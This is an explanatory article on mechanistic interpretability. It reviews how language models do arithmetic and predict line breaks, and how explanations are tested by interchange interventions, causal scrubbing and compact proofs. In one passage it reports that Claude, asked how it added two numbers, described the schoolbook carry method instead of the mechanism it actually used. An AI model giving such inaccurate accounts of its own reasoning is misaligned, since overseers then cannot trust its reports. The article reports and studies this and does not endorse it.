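### Do small networks have to come first?

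ARC argues that fully understanding the networks in *AlgZoo* is "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a large language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. It thinks networks with a few hundred parameters will probably need to become pretty easy for researchers to understand before they can fully understand one with billions.

This is a good argument against any claim to a general method for explaining networks, because such a method should work on a network with 16 neurons. It is a weaker argument that researchers have to explain small networks before large ones. A language model can find the second-largest of ten numbers, but it may not do so in the same tangled way. The small network had to fit its solution into 16 neurons, while ARC's more readable version used 22, and a large model has far more neurons than either.

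The modular addition network is some evidence for this reply. It has about 500 times as many parameters as the network ARC could not fully describe, yet people understand it much better. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Nanda and colleagues did not try to meet ARC's standard and their network has a limited number of possible inputs. Still, the number of parameters is clearly not the only thing that makes a network hard to describe.

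Some researchers have suggested that large models might be easier to understand than smaller ones. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* discusses Chris Olah's idea that very simple models use clear concepts, more capable ones use confused concepts, and models close to human ability use clear concepts again. Nanda was not convinced that this is true of language. He pointed out that one-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, which he said is completely unlike what happens with images.

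*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports tests from 2023 in which people tried to interpret nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the task easier, and none of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Cammarata later made GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, much more readable without making it larger, so design may matter more than size.

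Even if a larger model had clearer parts, it would probably use far more of them at once, as the largest Gemma 3 model does. Researchers would still have to work out how those parts combine, which nobody has yet done for the 16 neurons in ARC's network.

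## Do large models run short, general algorithms?

A language model might follow a short, general method on some tasks even if nobody can describe the whole model. Addition is a natural task to study because people know several methods for it and can check every answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier research on how language models add into work that finds an algorithm and work that finds a collection of heuristics. Three accounts have the most detailed evidence.

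### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. It tested them on bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with all four basic operations and numbers up to 300.

Nikankin and colleagues patched in activations from other problems and found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 96%. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the later MLPs, about 1.5% of the layer.

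Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On subtraction problems, one neuron is active when the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the answer has certain digits, or when the two numbers are equal. Each has a small effect, but together they can pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, a rule for answers between 150 and 180 and a rule for answers ending in 8 narrow the options to 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 fits a third rule, for answers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

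Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order. An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. The test was fairly lenient. For a rule that covered 1,000 problems, a neuron passed if at least 600 of them were among the 1,000 problems on which the neuron had the strongest effect. A neuron labeled "answer between 150 and 180" can therefore still miss many problems with answers in that range.

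The account predicts well which neurons matter for a given problem. When the researchers removed the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Removing neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem did much more damage than removing the same number from rules that don't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer cut accuracy to near zero at every stage of training they examined, so there was no sign of a separate algorithm that could take over.

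It is worse at predicting whether the model will get a problem right. The researchers expected the model to fail on problems that matched too few rules, but the problems it got wrong matched slightly more rules than the ones it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Predicting a mistake requires knowing how strongly each neuron responds to that particular problem, which the neuron's label doesn't specify.

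### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

The vectors for the numbers contain waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, along with a part that grows steadily. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix. If h(a) is the vector for the number a, they fit it as

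h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100]

where C is a matrix that places these nine quantities in the residual stream.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a vector for the right one. At the best layer, the model's own vector raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a standard nine-dimensional summary of the vectors raised it by 6.13. The helix still did better than the standard summary when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%, so it also predicts how the model represents numbers outside the fit.

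Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as some small networks do for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles on each circle are:

| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | What the total indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 130° | 212° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

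In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the answer, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark also wrote formulas, based on the same four periods, for the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and ablated all other neurons, the model achieved about 75% of the performance that the real inputs gave.

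The researchers could not isolate the rotation itself. They know that certain MLPs receive the helices for 36 and 59 and produce one for 95, and they suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities to do this. The helix for the answer also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and the researchers think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

The helix does help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Its wrong answers are 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Suppose the correct answer is 95. On the circles with 2, 5 and 10 numbers per turn, 85 is in the same place as 95. If the model scored each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the answer, and all four circles counted equally, 95 would score 4, 85 would score 3.8 and 94 would score 1.1, so a mistake of 10 would be much easier to make than a mistake of 1.

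Someone who adds on paper and forgets to carry also gets an answer that is 10 too low, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were no more likely to be 10 too low on those sums than on other sums. This is good evidence that GPT-J doesn't use the school method, although they worked out their explanation of the mistakes after seeing them. That explanation accounts for the kind of mistake GPT-J makes better than it accounts for which sums GPT-J gets wrong.

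They also suggest why a model would use circles when a straight line seems simpler. In GPT-J, a line fits the number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along that line gives the right answer for less than 20% of sums with answers up to 100, while GPT-J gets over 80% of them right. The line method fails because neighbouring numbers are so close together that small errors change the answer.

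### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They describe one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit.

On the first path, features for the numbers' approximate sizes activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates one for "the sum is near 92". On the second, features for the last digits activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, because the estimate already accounts for both full numbers.

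The features that combine two inputs work like entries in an addition table. There is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature that receives separate contributions from two numbers computes u(a) + v(b). Suppose it should be active for every pair that adds up to 5, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and for no other pair. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

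If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model has to compute features for narrower combinations first.

The evidence for the two paths comes from interventions. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path changed and the rough-size path stayed mostly the same. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. The account correctly predicted that the last digit would change in both cases, but it predicted the new digit only in the first.

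If the estimate on the first path were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. This account therefore also predicts answers that are off by 10, the most common kind of mistake in GPT-J.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had found the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same two paths as before, so Claude had described the method people learn at school instead of the one it had used.

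### Do the three accounts conflict?

The three accounts largely describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to the wave that repeats every ten numbers is most active for numbers with a particular last digit, so it looks like a rule such as "ends in 8". One that responds to a slower wave is active for a range of neighbouring numbers, so it looks like a rule such as "between 150 and 180". Anthropic's researchers found features similar to Nikankin and colleagues' rules, and regard their own two paths as essentially precise and imprecise versions of the rotation method.

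Claude's features for numbers that start with certain digits don't correspond to any of the waves. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied more operations and larger numbers, also consider waves only part of the mechanism. The helix works less well outside addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it explained less than the standard summary did for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

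The main disagreement is about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The MLPs may rotate the helix by a general formula that covers every pair of numbers, or they may use many separate table entries, in which case the formula describes only their combined effect. Both would give the same answers in normal operation, so telling them apart would take interventions like those that expose a memorised list of leap years. Claude has features for particular pairs of last digits, which favours the table, at least for that model.

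These findings may not apply to models that process numbers one digit at a time, because the studies of open models covered numbers that fit in a single token. Gemma 2 9B gives each digit its own token, so it needs some further procedure to combine them.

### How Claude decides where to end a line

Researchers have had more success with the task of predicting line breaks. Emails, code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. The model receives tokens but not their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

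In the paper's main example, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters. The current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left. The model therefore has to start a new line.

The model first estimates the number of characters in the current line. Attention heads in the first layer do this from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head is useful for a different range of lengths. Five heads in the first layer together explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

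Claude then compares the count with the width of the line. It represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, and the width as a position on a similar curve. One attention head rotates the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Its score is therefore highest when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. If the count and the width were each represented as a single number, the head would compare them by multiplying. A count of 42 would then score higher with a width of 100 than with a width of 50, even though a line of 100 characters has far more room left.

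One such head gives similar output for 5 and for 17 remaining characters, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Their combined output distinguishes all the relevant distances.

Finally, the model compares the space left, r, with the length of the next word, w. Late in the model, r and w vary along directions that are nearly at right angles, so a flat boundary at r − w = 0 separates words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to predict line breaks in real text. Their predictions would rank a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

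Interventions supported this description. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Putting a different count in those dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find inputs that mislead the model. The heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break. In records of code changes, some of them also attend to the symbol "@@", which marks a place where counting might need to start again. The researchers put "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break, which it had given a probability of 79% without the symbol.

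The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly pairs common in code, had a large one. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is close to what a predictive description should provide, because knowing the parts led the researchers to an unusual kind of failure. But they found it by checking what the heads do in other kinds of text, and the counting procedure alone would not have suggested "@@".

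Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles uncertainty and words made of several tokens. They also suspect the mechanism was so clear because line breaking is common in training text and the model does it well. Line breaking may therefore be easier to describe than most of what Claude does.

Two later studies examined models other than Claude. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer trained to break lines at a fixed width. The model developed a curve for counting characters at about the time its predictions became accurate. Removing the dimensions that hold the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares open models and finds that size alone does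 not determine how well they predict line breaks.

### The search for textbook algorithms

Gurnee and colleagues inferred a procedure from the model's features. Eberle and colleagues argue that researchers should also start from known algorithms and test whether models use them. They propose building a library of algorithmic primitives, basic operations such as copying a token, detecting a duplicate or retrieving a stored fact. Researchers would pair each primitive with simple tasks that require it and with the mechanisms that carry it out, then study how models combine primitives to solve harder problems.

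As an example, they tested whether Llama 3.1 uses a standard search algorithm to find its way between rooms. The prompt described which rooms connect, starting from a lobby, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a path was valid. The rooms formed a tree two steps deep. Breadth-first search would check all the rooms one step away before any room two steps away. Depth-first search would follow one branch to its end, then go back and try another.

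Eberle and colleagues hypothesized that each layer carries out one step of the search. At every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, they treated the two rooms with the most similar vectors as the connection being searched at that step. They compared this sequence with every order in which the two algorithms could search the tree. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24% matched depth-first search. The 70-billion-parameter version didn't match either algorithm closely.

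Eberle and colleagues suggest, based on the attention patterns, that the model gradually directs its attention to the correct path instead of searching the whole tree. Room tokens attended to the rooms before them, and the goal received the most attention in layers 13 and 14. The last token attended significantly more to rooms on the correct path in 14 of the 32 layers, and more to rooms on the wrong path in three.

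This result is weaker evidence against search than it might seem. A model could carry out a search without giving the current pair of rooms the most similar vectors, or could take several steps in one layer. The task also may not need a search. In a tree, only one connection leads to each room, so the model could start at the goal and follow the connections back to the lobby. The attention from rooms to earlier rooms is consistent with this method, but showing that the model uses it would require interventions.

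### How long would a full description be?

The number of facts a large model stores is a more general reason to doubt that it has a short description. Suppose a model has stored a million unrelated facts, each a choice among 1,000 possible answers. Recording one choice takes about 10 bits, so recording them all takes about 10 million bits, roughly the length of a long novel. Better wording can't avoid this, because a description of L bits can distinguish at most 2^L possibilities. A much shorter description would leave out most of the facts, so it could not predict the model's answers about them.

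The same problem affects procedures that have many exceptions. "GPT-J adds the two numbers" is short, but it gives the wrong prediction for about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested. If those sums followed no pattern, specifying which they were would take

log₂ C(10,000, 1,950) ≈ 7,100 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. It would take more bits to specify what GPT-J answers instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 98% of the sums right, identifying the exceptions would take at most about 1,400 bits.

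Understanding the mechanism can shorten the list of mistakes, because some of them follow a pattern. GPT-J, for example, makes more mistakes with larger numbers, and its wrong answers are usually off by 10. But Nikankin and colleagues' results suggest that a mistake can depend on small differences in the strength of thousands of neurons. If so, a description that predicts every mistake has to include those strengths.

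The best reply to this argument is that models may reuse the same parts for many tasks, so that one description covers all of them. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in a table of costs, in astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

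*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds hours, days and months by the same mechanism. To find the month six months after August, the model would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to 2, for February. Small networks trained on modular addition can compute the final answer directly. The study isolated 28 neurons that contribute to the shared mechanism, so researchers don't need a separate account of addition for each kind of calendar or clock problem. But it focuses on the addition step, and its findings may not apply to other models.

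Llama 3 8B reuses only some of its important neurons across the four basic arithmetic operations. For each operation, roughly 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation alone. A description of how the model adds would therefore cover only part of how it multiplies.

The length of a description also depends on the units researchers choose. In the line-breaking study, ten features represent the number of characters in the line, and other groups represent the line's width and the space left. A full list of these features' interactions would be long, but a curve and a rotation describe much of the same calculation briefly. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary length a "complexity tax". They could avoid some of it because they knew the curve represented the number of characters and could label each point on it. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that don't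 vary along a known scale.

A list of reusable parts would still have to include when the model uses each one. Lindsey and colleagues partly explained this for "(4 + 5) * 3". The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but features for the type of expression help it to use 9 as an intermediate step and answer "27". The researchers do not know how Claude recognises that a citation or a table of measurements calls for addition. Without knowing this, someone could understand exactly how Claude adds 36 and 59 and still be unable to predict whether it will add them in a new text.

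## How can a proposed algorithm be tested against the network?

The simplest test of a proposed algorithm is to compare its answers with the network's. A mismatch shows that the algorithm is wrong or incomplete, but several different procedures could produce matching answers, as with the leap-year network. Researchers learn more by changing something inside the network and checking whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

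### Swapping intermediate values

Suppose a network adds three single-digit numbers, a, b and c. A researcher suspects that it first computes S = a + b, holds S in a group of neurons, L, and then adds c. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain a form of patching called an interchange intervention.

The test needs two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). The researcher patches the activations that L has on the source into a run on the base. If L holds a + b, the network should now compute 4 + 5 + 3 and answer 12. If the source is (a′, b′, c′), the general prediction is

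N_{L←(a′, b′, c′)}(a, b, c) = a′ + b′ + c

The left side is the network's answer to the base after the swap, and the right side is the algorithm's answer after the same change to S. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs. If the equation holds for all million pairs, and a similar one holds for the neurons that carry c, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

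Testing only a few pairs can be misleading. If L held b + c instead of a + b, the swap above would still give 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the answer would be 12 if L holds a + b and 15 if it holds b + c.

If later layers ignore L, the answer stays at 6. A linear probe shows whether a researcher can read a + b from the activations in L, but not whether the network uses that sum.

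In larger networks the equation rarely holds for every pair, so researchers report the share of swaps for which it does, called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* explains how this share measures approximate abstraction. Geiger and colleagues tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of a difficult test set right and partly matched the steps of a logical procedure. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

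A variable may also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this case, distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the activations instead of a group of neurons. If h and h′ are the activations on the base and the source, and v is a direction of length 1, the swap is

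h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Each swap changes only the part of h that lies along v. Training adjusts v to make the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended this method to Alpaca, an early open model that follows instructions and has 7 billion parameters. The task was to say "yes" only if a price fell between two given amounts, and Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

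They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Intermediate value | Highest interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% |
| The two limits together, as one interval | 72% |

Swaps can distinguish these algorithms even though they give the same answers. Suppose the base question is whether $5.00 is between $1.00 and $7.00, and the source question is whether $3.50 is between $4.00 and $9.00. The source price is below its lower limit. If the swap transfers that fact, the answer to the base question should change to "no". If it transfers the source's interval, the answer should stay "yes", because $5.00 is also between $4.00 and $9.00.

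Random directions gave an accuracy of about 50% for the first two algorithms and 60% for the others, so checking the limits is clearly the better account. The researchers also tested directions found with the range $5.49 to $8.49 on the range $2.51 to $5.51, and accuracy did not fall. For the algorithm with two limits, accuracy fell only from 86% to 83% when they added irrelevant text or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

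These checks matter because the search learns a rotation with 16.8 million numbers, which could produce a match by chance. On a model with random parameters, which could not do the task, the search still reached 69% accuracy at some tokens, but accuracy fell to 0% on every check.

The result still falls short of an algorithm-level description. It does not explain how Alpaca compares two prices, which is the harder part of the task. The algorithm also never makes a mistake, while Alpaca is wrong 15% of the time. And the researchers could only test algorithms they had thought of, so another might fit equally well.

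Later work has mostly used interchange interventions as a tool. *CAuSE* (2025), for example, uses them to train written explanations of a classifier to match its behavior. It builds on *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trained networks to respond to swaps as a chosen algorithm would.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Searching for a direction can also turn up one that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that has three hidden neurons and simply copies its input:

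h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would affect the output if it were not.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two neurons, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations, which become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if v had carried the input. In a normal run, however, neither of these neurons contributes to the output. The swap changes the output because it takes the difference in the first neuron's activation between the two inputs and adds half of it to the second neuron, which does feed into the output.

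Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes the order of the names, although the original circuit study had found no significant contribution from that layer. Swapping the whole layer's activations did not push the model towards the wrong name, but swapping only along the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 47% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that layer's activations have no effect on its output, so there are many such directions for a search to find.

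A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. It reduced the logit difference by 141%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still reduced it by 128% after the researchers removed the ignored part.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), the Alpaca researchers and two colleagues dispute the word "illusion", arguing that the directions reflect real facts about how the network represents information. In the three-neuron network, the choice of axes determines which pathway counts as dormant. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but point out that a similar change of axes in a transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

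The reply also notes that the swap in GPT-2's MLP layer changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, and calls this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the logits matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components often contribute to the same task. Both points are reasonable, but the comparison with swapping the whole layer is the most useful evidence. If that swap has almost no effect, a direction inside the layer is a poor explanation of how the model normally gets its answer.

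### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests the parts of a network that matter under the hypothesis. Most hypotheses also imply that the rest of the network is irrelevant. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test both claims together.

The method replaces each activation with one chosen at random from those that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. When the input to the adding network is (1, 2, 3), L can take its activations from (0, 3, 8), because a + b is 3 in both cases. The neurons that carry c can take theirs from (7, 7, 3). Activations that should be irrelevant can come from any input.

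The procedure then repeats one step further back. Since L now takes its value from (0, 3, 8), the activations that carry a into L can come from any input where a is 0, and those that carry b from any input where b is 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer 6 after all these replacements. Causal scrubbing keeps the variables the same and checks whether the answer is unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention changes a variable and checks for the predicted new answer.

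Redwood first applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Redwood hypothesized that two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and closed ones, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis also included details of how the heads get this information. A score of 100% meant that the network did as well as before, and 0% that it did as badly as if the labels were shuffled. The network scored 88% when the test included the details for the first two heads, 84% when it included those for the third, and 72% when it included those for all three. The hypothesis was therefore roughly right, but its errors grew as it became more specific.

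The second test was on induction heads, the standard example of a mechanism with a short description. In a two-layer model, that description recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. The researchers raised this to 86% by expanding the description so that the heads compared three consecutive tokens instead of one, and by adding several other routes for information. The short description captures the main idea but leaves out a lot of what the heads do in this model.

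Causal scrubbing cannot detect some errors. In the leap-year network, it could not distinguish "divisible by 4" from "listed as leap" on the tested years, because both allow the same replacements. As with faithfulness scores, a hypothesis can also score higher than it should by leaving out parts that make the network worse at the task.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Months after the method was published, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50% could come from an explanation that is mostly right but lacks some details, or from one that is basically wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* takes a more formal approach, applying statistical tests to six published circuits.

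Shlegeris later described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to stop working on it. He thought few others had adopted the method partly because it made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that the rotation-based explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

### What an average can hide

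Most of these scores are averages, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a network follows the full Gregorian leap-year rule, and the proposed algorithm is the shorter rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. The algorithm would score 99.25% over 400 years, and all its errors would be on century years.

Averages can also make a weak effect look strong. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment, the logit difference was about 3.5 before the swap. A 47% reduction leaves about 1.9, which still favours the right name, so a swap can remove nearly half of the average difference while changing almost none of the answers. When the measure is average loss, an explanation may even make the network do better on some inputs and worse on others, and the errors cancel out. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reporting the worst cases and the share of individual answers they predicted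 correctly.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The strongest test is to use the proposed algorithm to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove a minimum accuracy for them across all possible inputs. The main experiments used 151 networks, each with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

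Running the network on all 64⁴ input sequences, about 16.8 million, proves its accuracy without anyone having to understand it. This is impossible for a large language model, which has far too many possible inputs. An explanation is useful if it gives a shorter proof, so Gross and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation the proof needs and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the real accuracy.

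In these networks, the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Suppose the sequence is 12, 7, 40, 25. The head averages what it copies from the four positions, so the effect of having both 12 and 7 lies between the effect of having only 12 and the effect of having only 7. If the network always answers 40 when the numbers are 40, 25 and copies of 12, and also when they are 40, 25 and copies of 7, it must answer 40 on the original sequence too. In all these sequences 25 stays last, because the head's query depends on the last number. The proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers, which reduces 16.8 million cases to a few hundred thousand at most.

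Proofs that are shorter still use more of the explanation. Attention depends mainly on the size of a number, so these proofs can treat all the much smaller numbers together. They have to assume the worst possible value for any part of the calculation that the explanation doesn't cover.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
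| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat much smaller numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use cheaper limits on the remaining errors | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The first shortcut needs about 4 million times less computation and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next cuts computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. (The last two rows show the same number of operations only because of rounding.) The shortest proofs give weak guarantees because the explanation is only approximately true. For several kinds of proof, the guarantees were better for networks whose attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers. This is some evidence that the guarantee measures how well the explanation fits.

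A false explanation can make a causal scrubbing score too high, but it can only make a guarantee weaker. A weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is false, though, because a better proof might exist.

### Why small errors accumulate

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Suppose a calculation includes 10,000 unexplained contributions, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is usually around 1. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without justifying it, so it has to allow for a total of 100.

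The problem gets worse when one part of the network multiplies the errors of another. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to a simple pattern based on the size of each number. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless.

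Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases, similar to the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates. These arguments would give better estimates for larger networks, but without the guarantee that a proof provides.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Proofs have helped settle a disagreement about small networks. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form what mathematicians call a group, since any two can be combined into another and each can be undone. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two of these rearrangements and output the combined one, then published two different explanations of how the networks do this.

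*A Toy Model of Universality* argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and finds the answer that matches the product. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that each neuron checks something simpler, such as whether the combined rearrangement moves the second object to fifth place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers that also don't move it there.

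*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both explanations describe real properties of the neurons, but neither explains precisely how the neurons combine to give the answer. The matrix explanation does not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The other explanation specifies when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how strongly the neuron responds when they don't.

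These gaps became clear when the team tried to use the explanations to prove how accurate the networks were. They trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. Proofs based on Stander and colleagues' explanation could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network, because the proofs had to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation left something unspecified. The team could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either.

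The weights turned out to have more structure. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of the five objects moves the vectors in the same way. The network has one neuron for every pair of vectors, or 25 in total. An ideal network with this structure treats all pairs of inputs in the same way, so if it is right on one pair, it is right on all. The proof therefore needs only one run of the ideal network and a limit on how far the real network differs from it.

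This proof took about a third of the time needed to check every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks.

For about half of the 100 networks, the guarantee was 0%. The team inspected these networks and found that many departed from the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. The researchers learned from the failed proofs that they did not yet understand these networks, which they might otherwise have assumed were like the rest.

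The new explanation also accounts for a previously unexplained result, that networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs only 25 neurons for a complete set of pairs, while the rarer kind needs 100.

Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation with causal interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it, so passing the interventions was weak evidence for the explanation. Wu and Jaburi's team also notes that a guarantee of 0% from its own test is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been too conservative.

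### Predictions made beforehand

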